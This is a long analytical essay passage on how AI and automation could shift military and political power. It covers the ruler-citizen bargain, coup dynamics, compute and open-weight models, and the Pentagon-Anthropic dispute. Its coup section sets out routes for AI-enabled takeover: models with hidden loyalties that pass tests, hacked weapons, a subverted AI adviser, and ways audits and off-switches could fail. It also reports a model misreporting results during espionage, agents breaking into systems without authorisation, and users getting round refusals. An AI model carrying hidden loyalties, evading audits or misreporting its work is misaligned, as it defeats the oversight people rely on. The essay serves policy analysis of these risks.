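Rich states with few young people have the most obvious reason to automate. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in 2025, largely because there were fewer young men to conscript. If automation made money rather than soldiers the limit on how many weapons a country can use, a country with 100,000 soldiers could use as many as one with 500,000 and the same military budget. In *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, Bidochko (2026) sees Ukraine's methods as a model for smaller countries that border Russia, but adds that drones cannot replace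 alliances, air defence or conventional forces. A populous rival can also automate, and if it is rich as well, it keeps its advantage.

Machines would give small wealthy groups, such as cartels, secrecy as well as labour. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of becoming an informer in a given year, a group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one informer that year, and a group of 20 has an 18 per cent chance. A cartel that used machines could raid and intimidate with fewer people, but it could not easily hold or govern a town, because machines do those tasks worst.

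Rulers who distrust their own people could gain the most politically from replacing soldiers with machines. Many already rely on foreign fighters or on soldiers from a favoured region or ethnic group, who are less likely to sympathise with protesters. Machines would have no such sympathy. But these rulers would need machines that can control a population, which is much harder than delivering ammunition.

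### The bargain between rulers and the people they need

Several writers fear that a ruler who needs fewer people will also treat them worse. Their argument has four steps:

1. Modern rulers have needed large numbers of people to fight, work and pay taxes.
2. This need gave people bargaining power, which they used to win rights and public services.
3. AI will reduce the need for both soldiers and workers.
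4. Rulers who need people less will concede less, and may take back what they have conceded.

The first two steps come largely from Charles Tilly's historical account, in which rulers had to bargain with their subjects to pay for war. In one clear example from the era of mass armies, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

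The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops the last two steps by comparing AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people, because it does not need to tax their work. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace most labour to have the same effect on many more countries. Governments would tax a few AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and citizens would lose their economic leverage. In their military example, bronze was scarce, so a small warrior elite could dominate the battlefield, but iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated.

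The bronze example shows that Orwell's rule doesn't account for how many people it takes to use a weapon. Iron weapons were cheap and needed many people. Cheap drones that need few people could spread armed force among more groups and still leave ordinary people with less influence over their rulers.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues pay more attention to the police and the army. They argue that even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, which limits him in two ways. He cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that his soldiers and police come from, and they may refuse an order, as has happened in several coups. Automation would weaken both limits, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. Drago and Laine mainly describe powerful people who lose their reasons to care about everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues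 describe a process that nobody has to plan, in which each government automates to save money or keep up with rivals, and in the end even politicians may lose control of decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### Oil, dictators and the end of conscription

Oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy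 before it found oil, has shared the income widely.

Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them later, and that surveillance and autonomous drones would make revolt less of a threat. The second reply assumes that machines can suppress a population, the capability with the least evidence. Drones have also helped rebels, including early in Myanmar's war. Norway's example supports Drago and Laine's view that institutions built before the money arrives can protect people. Today's democracies would start with such institutions in place.

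Mass armies have also served dictators. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union conscripted millions without giving them any say in government. Onorato and colleagues' finding that railways enlarged armies therefore does not show that railways made governments more democratic. But dictators who needed soldiers sometimes paid for their loyalty. The Nazi government gave soldiers' wives generous allowances, partly because it feared a repeat of the unrest of 1918. Governments that needed soldiers seem to have provided material benefits more reliably than rights.

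Democracies have also survived the end of conscription. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. None of them took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted, which is good evidence that rights can outlast the military need that helped create them. It is weaker evidence about a future with advanced AI, because all three governments still needed taxpayers, workers and volunteers.

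Most rich democracies had thus given up mass armies long before AI could replace a soldier. Automating their armies further would probably change the bargain with citizens much less than losing tax revenue from ordinary workers would. In a dictatorship, the size of the security forces matters more. A ruler with automated forces would still depend on the technicians, operators and commanders who run them, but he would need fewer people and could afford to pay each of them more. In the example above, a ruler with five drones needs the loyalty of 36 people instead of 100.

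## Coups and the capture of existing forces

An actor that cannot raise an army may be able to take one over. The main barrier to a coup is getting enough people to go along with it. A few hundred soldiers who seize a capital can put their leader in command of the whole army by the next morning. If machines replaced some of the people whose cooperation a plotter needs, the barrier would be even lower.

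### What officers expect of one another

*Seizing Power*, Singh's 2014 book on military coups, covers 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Lawfare's review, 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt in that period, as did 76 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa, 67 per cent in Latin America and 50 per cent in Asia.

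Singh compares three ways of understanding a coup, as a battle won by the side with more force, as an election won by the side with more supporters, or as a coordination game. In a coordination game, each person mainly wants to do what the others do, as drivers want to keep to the same side of the road. Singh argues that coups are coordination games. Officers do not want to fight their own army, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous it is for them to choose the wrong side.

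An officer's expectation of whether a coup will succeed can outweigh his opinion of the government. Suppose he values being on the winning side at 10 points and prefers the present government by 2 points. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth 10p to him and opposing it is worth 10(1 − p) + 2, so he joins once p exceeds 0.6. A colleague who dislikes the government by the same margin joins once p exceeds 0.4. Despite their different opinions, both stay loyal if they put the coup's chance of success at 20 per cent, and both join if they put it at 80 per cent.

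Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson says that plotters have often seized radio stations and announced that the army was behind them, because the claim becomes more believable if nobody contradicts it. He thinks a tenth of the army could win this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, provided those soldiers did not know how many others agreed with them.

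The theory also accounts for some well-known failures. In July 2016 Turkish plotters forced a state television presenter to read their statement, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on another channel by video call and told people to go into the streets. Officers could then see that the coup could still fail. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of Wagner, sent thousands of his fighters towards Moscow. Few army units tried to stop them, but none publicly joined, and he gave up within a day.

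Singh's evidence is stronger on what coup plotters try to do than on how much their actions help them. Plotters who capture a radio station may also have more troops or better plans than those who fail to capture one, and participants who backed the winner may later overstate how uncertain they were.

### When soldiers refuse

Rulers can also lose their soldiers' obedience during mass protests. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The article counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, and excluded routine desertion by individuals.

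Such defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. Among nonviolent campaigns, they multiplied the odds of success over failure by about 46. A campaign otherwise equally likely to succeed or fail would have about a 98 per cent chance of success with a defection. Among violent campaigns, the estimated effect was only about a doubling of the odds, which could have been due to chance. Nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely than violent ones to cause defections, contrary to what Stephan and Chenoweth expected.

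The 46-fold estimate deserves caution. It comes from 94 campaigns, each recorded only in its peak year, so the data do not show whether soldiers defected before or after a campaign began to win. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause. If Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect to win, some of them defected because the campaign was already close to winning. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a mass defection, perhaps because officials or business leaders withdrew their support instead.

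The wider claim that nonviolence works better than violence is now in dispute. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reproduced the results of *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011), the book that grew out of the article. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein 2026) found that the book misreported some results and that modest changes to the statistical model removed nonviolence's clear advantage. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026 and, in August, a working paper defending the evidence. The dispute is about whether peaceful campaigns beat violent ones, and its outcome does not change the fact that rulers need soldiers who obey.

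Soldiers who abandon a ruler do not necessarily bring democracy. *Revolutions and the Military*, by Koehler and Albrecht, found that when commanders stage a coup after a mass uprising, they usually try to preserve the authoritarian system. *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday*, from kolaking, found that from the Arab Spring of 2011 to 2019, mass protest was no longer systematically linked to the fall of authoritarian regimes. The researchers do not know why, but robot soldiers cannot be the reason, because no ruler had them in those years.

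### The case for AI-enabled coups

The fullest argument that AI could remove the need for willing soldiers is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025, it described these abilities as "far beyond those we see today", but cited many researchers and industry leaders who thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

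One of the three risk factors Forethought names is AI that openly obeys a single leader. The leader could use it to replace officers, officials and workers who might refuse him. A head of state who commands the armed forces would not need to hide this arrangement, because he could claim that their machines should follow his orders.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, which Forethought compares to those of a human spy. Such a system would appear to serve the army or the public but secretly act for someone else, most probably the head of the company that built it. That person could order one generation of AI systems to build the same loyalty into the next, until the loyalty reached systems that the army bought. Researchers have built simple models that hide a goal until a signal appears. In 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and inserting it took so much technical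 work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A few executives or officials might be able to use millions of copies of a system that nobody else could match. Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer leading developers, and automation to leave fewer people at each one working with its best models. The factors reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI systems for research, all loyal to him, could much more easily insert a hidden loyalty that outside auditors could not detect.

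### Four routes to military power

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three of them require an army that has already deployed fully autonomous weapons or robots on a large scale, though not throughout its forces.

| Route | What happens | Likely plotter | Army already automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Machines obey one leader even when the order is illegal | Head of state or senior officer | Yes |
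| Hidden loyalty | Machines pass their tests but secretly obey an outsider | Head of an AI company | Yes |
| Hacking | A plotter disables some machines and takes control of others | Someone with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else | Yes |
| Secret build-up | Automated laboratories and factories make a private force | Head of an AI company, or a ruler who abuses procurement | No |

The secret build-up avoids the need for an automated army but requires the most capable AI, which would have to design new weapons and run the factories that make them. Forethought argues that secrecy would be easier without human workers who might talk. But a private force on any scale would also need land, electricity, materials and parts for its factories, and its suppliers could talk too. Davidson told Filan that a coup of this kind depends on "more sci-fi-esque claims" about what superintelligent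 AI could do.

AI could also help human soldiers carry out an ordinary coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support, as earlier plotters did by radio. This would work only if officers trusted the adviser's messages about their colleagues more than what those colleagues told them by telephone.

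A head of state can remove the limits on his office one at a time, as happened in Venezuela, instead of seizing power suddenly. Scholars call this an executive coup. Davidson considers mature democracies fairly safe from military coups but less safe from executive ones. AI could advise such a leader on strategy, monitor his opponents and do the work of officials who might have resigned or leaked information. Forethought thinks AI could help in these ways even if the army remained entirely human.

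### Whether armies would field the machines

Forethought expects armies to be cautious about autonomous weapons but to deploy them anyway, because each will fear that a rival will do so first. It argues that in a crisis, warnings about a coup would sound speculative compared with the threat of defeat.

The war in Ukraine supports only part of this prediction. Fear of defeat has made Ukraine's army adopt robots and drones very quickly, but almost all of them still have human operators. Neither side has an autonomous battalion, so neither has had to decide whether such a unit should obey the country's president.

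A coup could succeed with only partial automation. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters stopped other forces from intervening. Armed drones might do this well, since they can make a road too dangerous for a relief column. But someone also has to occupy ministries, arrest opponents and guard them, and machines are worst at this work. The first coups to use military AI would therefore probably still need human accomplices, but fewer. A coup by one person with no human help, which Forethought considers possible, is much further away.

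Rulers who distrust their own soldiers have a further reason to automate. Some already keep a separate force to guard against the regular army, as Saudi Arabia does with its National Guard. But the regular army's officers would presumably see that obedient machines were meant to guard against them, and would have the expertise and a strong reason to object to the purchase.

Davidson expects the executive route to face the fewest technical obstacles, because a head of state can demand obedient machines in public and defend the demand as legitimate. The head of a company has to keep his plan secret for years. Long after he hid a loyalty in a model, someone could discover it by running a new test on a stored copy. Davidson also doubts that one general-purpose model would run an army's machines directly. An army would probably have hundreds of specialised systems for different equipment, and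 its engineers and contractors would inspect them, partly out of fear of foreign spies. He thinks it might be impossible to secretly control them all.

### Whether rivals would stop a coup

Filan objected to Davidson that if AI helps coup plotters, it might also help the people who want to stop them. If a parliament, a rival general and a competing company had AI as good as the plotters', each could look for signs of a plot, and the plotters would gain no advantage in planning.

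Davidson answers that equally good AI does not give everyone equal control of the weapons. A president's opponents could have an excellent AI system to advise them, but they could not load it into robots that the government owned. Rival AI is therefore a good check on exclusive access to AI, but it does little to counter machines that openly obey a leader. Opponents would have to win the argument against such machines before the army deployed them.

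Forethought proposes dividing the work among several suppliers. This could provide a stronger check, because a company whose system ran only part of the army could not be sure how the rest would behave. But it may require more suppliers than it seems. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's autonomous weapons, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would compromise a third of the weapons. By Singh's reasoning, a third of an army can be enough for a coup if it moves while everyone else hesitates. Forethought adds that several contractors would offer little protection if they all used the same developer's AI to design their weapons.

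Plotters might also be afraid of their own AI. Filan suggested that a company able to build a model with a hidden loyalty should worry that the model had other hidden aims and would seize power for itself. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have private tests that it had never taught the model to pass, and if it was already willing to sell the model widely, the hidden loyalty might add little to its fears. He accepted that the worry could deter a company that had to push its AI into the army faster than it thought safe.

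### Whose law a machine would follow

Forethought wants military AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers sometimes do. Today, the human operators of military systems are responsible for using them legally. Davidson thinks current American law might allow a robot army that simply obeyed the president, although he believes this would go against the Constitution's intent.

Developers already train models to refuse some requests, but users still find ways around the refusals. This problem could be worse in an army of AI systems. Human soldiers differ in their beliefs and courage, so some may refuse an order that others obey, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to respond in the same way. A model that refused reliably would therefore be a firmer check on a leader than any human army. But if the leader found a justification that one copy accepted, perhaps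 with the help of another AI, the rest would probably accept it too.

The harder problem is deciding what the law requires during a constitutional crisis. In June 2009 the Supreme Court of Honduras ordered the arrest of President Manuel Zelaya, and soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica. The officers said they had acted on a lawful order, but the United Nations General Assembly condemned the removal as a coup. A machine trained to follow the law would have had to choose between obeying the president who commanded the army and obeying the court that had ordered his arrest. Its designers would in effect have made that choice years earlier, and whoever controlled its software updates could change that choice.

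Machines that only refused to join a coup would not be enough to stop it. Davidson notes that if 10 per cent of an automated army secretly obeyed a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis, the 10 per cent could win. To prevent this, the other machines would have to act against the coup, but an army whose machines decided for themselves when to fight their commanders would also be dangerous.

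Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens and human soldiers would deal with any uprising. The rule avoids many hard questions about legality. But a coup seldom requires much shooting, and the rule would still allow machines to block roads or surround a parliament.

### Seizing weapons by hacking

Of the capabilities on Forethought's list, cyber attack has the clearest evidence of progress since the report appeared. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude model for espionage against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported results it had not achieved.

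In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran models through a 32-step simulated network attack. They completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and later in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the increase could be chance, but even three successes show that a model can sometimes finish such an attack. Also in 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation.

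These results are a long way from control of an army. A spy only has to copy information and leave, but a plotter would have to make weapons carry out orders and stop their owners from switching them off or taking them back. Armed forces keep many of their networks apart from the internet, and most weapons have a crew or operator who would notice a strange order and could ignore it. The simulated attack did not test a model against any of these obstacles.

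A coup by hacking would also require many successes at nearly the same time. If a plotter had a 60 per cent chance against each of ten separate networks, the chance of taking all ten would be about 0.6 per cent. But if all ten shared one flaw, breaking into one might open the rest. Forethought therefore worries about an army whose machines all come from one source, especially if AI designs them hastily and reuses the same software.

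Hackers could influence a coup by confusing people long before they could do so by controlling weapons. An intruder who cut a government's communications for a few hours, or sent false orders through them, could make officers think the government had already fallen. Erdoğan's video call during the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey shows how much can depend on a leader's ability to reach the public. Now that AI can imitate a president's face and voice, officers might also doubt a genuine call.

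### Safeguards and their costs

Forethought proposes rules for how governments may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of access and authority. Under these rules, no single person could command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several human officers, each in charge of a small number of machines, or need approval from several senior officials, and a court might be able to block the orders.

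Shared approval works well only if the officials are independent. If each of three officials had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an illegal order, and they decided separately, all three would agree less than 1 per cent of the time. If the president had chosen all three for their loyalty, the requirement would hardly slow him down. Some military decisions also leave no time to consult three people, so commanders would ask for exceptions, which a plotter could use.

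Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's inner workings and training data for hidden loyalties. Inside the developer, separate teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review all the code. Security would have to hold even against the chief executive. These measures slow research and expose commercial secrets, which gives companies a reason to resist them. Auditors might also miss hidden loyalties if their AI is weaker than the developer's.

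Forethought also proposes fitting autonomous weapons with an off-switch that people could operate remotely and that would not depend on the AI's judgement. The switch could stop a coup, but a plotter who captured it could disable the loyal machines and leave his own running.

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to cancel the safeguards first. Forethought accepts this risk but thinks the safeguards would still help. A government cannot unilaterally change the terms of a company's contract, and other powerful people would have reasons to defend rules that protect them. Many potential plotters may also be opportunists who would act only if they already had the chance.

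That reasoning assumes courts, legislatures and companies that can refuse, and Forethought limits its analysis of safeguards to democracies. Davidson thinks the risk of an executive coup is especially high in China and Russia, where rulers have already removed most limits on their power. He told Filan that it "sometimes feels a bit hopeless" to think about preventing one there. Democracies could refuse to sell advanced AI to such governments, but he expects that this would only delay them until China builds and sells its own.

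Wider access to AI conflicts with keeping dangerous AI from armed groups. Forethought would share strategic advice with almost everyone, but weapons research only with several overseeing bodies. Tools for cyber attack would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and gave selected companies access to repair their software. This gave defenders time, but Anthropic alone decided who received access. Publishing the model would have ended that private control, but also given the same tool to cartels and rebels.

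## Who controls the AI: companies, governments and open models

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos because it kept the model on computers it controlled. For another model, that choice might belong to a chip supplier, a government or nobody. The table covers each stage of AI from the chips to the user.

| Stage | Who controls it | What an armed group needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Chip makers, data-centre owners, governments that license exports | Nothing, if someone else trains the model |
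| Training | A few developers, mostly in the United States and China | Nothing, unless it wants a model of its own |
| Finished model | The developer, until it publishes the parameters | An account or a downloaded copy |
| Permission to use it | The developer, if the model stays on its servers | An account that stays open, or an open-weight model |
| Running it | Whoever owns the computers | Its own computers or rented ones |

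Control is tightest over chips and training, and an armed group can skip both if somebody publishes a good enough model.

### Computing at the top

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. American technology companies buy a large share of these chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Some of this pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street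 trema*.

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the resulting data centres with satellite images and building permits. In its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November is one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is second with about 946. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The order of the top two is uncertain, because about one in five of these estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

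One company may own a data centre while another uses it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, as its user.

The four companies plan to spend more than twice as much in 2026 as China spent on its armed forces in 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates China's military spending that year at $314 billion, and puts US spending at about $1 trillion and the world total at about $2.7 trillion.

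Military budgets pay for soldiers, fuel and weapons, while the companies buy computers that mostly serve advertisers, office workers and other businesses. Computing becomes armed force only when someone combines it with weapons, supplies and people who obey. A company with a gigawatt of computing and no weapons could not stop the police from entering its site. Its data centres also stand in known places and need a steady supply of electricity, so the government that controls the territory can shut them down or take them over.

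Most governments have access to far less computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. One site is a poor measure of a whole country, but China is the United States' main competitor in AI, and smaller states have even less.

### How far behind open models are

Finished models spread much more widely than the computers that train them. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, between January and May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

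Catching up with a leading AI model can take much less computing than building it did. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which came out the previous August. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing to train as GPT-5, although Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Later developers can learn from published research, and some train their models on a stronger model's answers.

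The gap between open and closed models may be different for skills that matter in a conflict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for cyber attack in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge and others for an expert with ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

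In the 32-step exercise described above, one of the longer attacks, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or failed to keep a long task on track. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI uses different tests, so this does not necessarily mean the gap has widened. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, likewise found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber attack than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Developers can also tune their models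 to well-known public tests, which would make the gap on those tests look smaller than it really is.

The supply of open models depends on a few companies that can stop publishing them, and nearly all of the leading ones are Chinese. Alibaba releases the parameters of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI's table lists the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through a company's servers. If every developer stopped publishing, open models would fall another month behind the best closed models each month, although everyone would keep the copies they already had.

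### What a six-month lag means

If a group needs only a certain level of ability, such as enough to translate manuals or break into a poorly protected police database, a fixed lag between closed and open models delays the group but doesn't stop it. About six months after a closed model can do the job, the group can download one that can do it too, and it keeps that ability even as frontier models improve.

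A better-equipped opponent may not be able to cancel the advantage either. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security patches into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the patches. A government with a newer model could find and patch the flaws sooner, but it would still have to get the patches onto people's computers.

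A group that has to match a state's newest model is in a worse position. Suppose AI's contribution to fighting strength doubles every six months and the group is always six months behind. In the earlier example, where the state has 100 units of strength and the group has 10, AI might then multiply the state's strength by eight and the group's by four. The group would have 40 units, enough to mount its raid, which takes 20, but at m = 1 its chance of winning would be about 5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if both had the same model. If AI's contribution doubled every three months, the same lag would reduce the group's chance to about 2 per cent.

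Newer models could instead stop adding to fighting strength, in which case the group would catch up within six months. This may already have happened for tasks such as translation, which older models do well.

A state's advantage also depends on how quickly it adopts new models. An army that takes a year to approve a model would be using one that was at the frontier a year ago. An armed group that downloads the latest open model, equivalent to the frontier of six months ago, would then have a better model than the army.

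### Running a model

After downloading a model, a group still has to run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year. The largest open models need a powerful server. A group could rent one, but the rental company could close the account or report the group to the police.

AISI estimated the cost of one long simulated attack, at the developers' advertised prices, at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. At $46 each, $10,000 would pay for about 217 attempts. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 89 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because repeated attempts at the same target often fail for the same reason. But a state with ten thousand times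 as much money could not do much better against that one target. Its money would matter more in a long contest, where it could attack thousands of targets, or check thousands of its own systems, at the same time.

Weapons need much less computing than this. Vision of Humanity reports that Russia's V2U attack drones identify their targets with a small onboard Nvidia chip. Nvidia is an American company and the United States restricts such exports to Russia, so small chips are evidently hard to keep from a determined state. They may be even harder to keep from a group that a friendly state backs.

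### Restricted release

Developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by giving it to only some of their customers. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. As with Mythos, the developer chose who got access. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The lag between closed and open models determines how much time defenders gain when access to a model is restricted. Suppose the companies with access start with 1,000 serious flaws in their software and use the model to repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. About 210 flaws remain if open models catch up in seven months, and about 410 if they catch up in four.

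The benefit of restricted release also depends on which organisations the developer gives access to. The maker of a widely used operating system is an obvious choice because one repair can protect hundreds of millions of people. A small country's defence ministry may run old software that nobody else uses, so it would gain little from that repair, and it might have no way to ask for access itself. Restricted release can therefore protect the public while widening the gap between states that have good relations with an American AI company and those that do not.

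Outsiders may also gain access to a restricted model by stealing its parameters or using an approved customer's account. In the GTG-1002 campaign, spies misused a closed model without stealing it.

Supporters of open models object that restricting them deprives defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the research organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a criminal gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The two are partly talking about different defenders, since an AI company has the staff to use an open model in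 an emergency but most hospitals and provincial police forces do not.

### When a company can cut off a war effort

Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Musk's company SpaceX, is the clearest case of an army depending on a private supplier. Starlink is not an AI service, but SpaceX runs it remotely and can switch it off, as an AI company can with a closed model. Ukraine used Starlink to connect its units from the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. That September, Musk refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

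In 2023, the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, which made the supply depend less on Musk's personal decisions. SpaceX's control also benefited Ukraine in February 2026, when the company cut off terminals that Russian troops were using without permission, after Ukraine asked for help.

Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, argues that companies with this kind of control can coerce, influence or offer incentives to smaller states deciding whether to use force. She attributes this power to the companies' control of data, computing, energy, communications and skilled workers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have an estimated 70 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure. At least 18 American technology companies helped Ukraine after the invasion, many free of charge, and they could have declined. Australia has arranged for an Amazon subsidiary to run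 a cloud system for its top-secret military and intelligence data.

Hammond-Errey's examples are stronger evidence that governments depend on these companies than that companies decide whether a war happens. In none of them did a company make a state start a war or give one up. She points out that, outside the United States, there is little research on how governments make such decisions.

One of her examples also shows the power of a state. In May 2025, after the United States had sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft reportedly blocked his official email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but if it did block the account, it was probably complying with its own government. A foreign ministry that stores its files with an American company may therefore face a greater risk from the US government than from the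 company's executives.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic tested whether a company can refuse its own government. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to put technology it had bought to any lawful use. Neither side gave way, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had previously applied this label only to foreign adversaries.

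The designation required the military's other contractors and suppliers to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so it threatened much more than the company's own Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that Anthropic warned it could lose billions of dollars in business. A government can therefore put heavy pressure on a company that earns little from government contracts, if the company's other customers want government work.

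Two courts then ruled differently, under different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the company's technology works. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives did not matter. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover a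 contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). After the ruling, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the rest of the government could still use Claude. Anthropic was considering a further challenge.

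Whether a supplier can disable an army's AI during a war depends partly on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change it or switch it off. If the army has its own copy on a closed network, the supplier can change that copy only if the army installs an update. But any refusals the developer trained into the model remain in the army's copy. The army would have to retrain or replace the model to remove them, which could take too long during a war.

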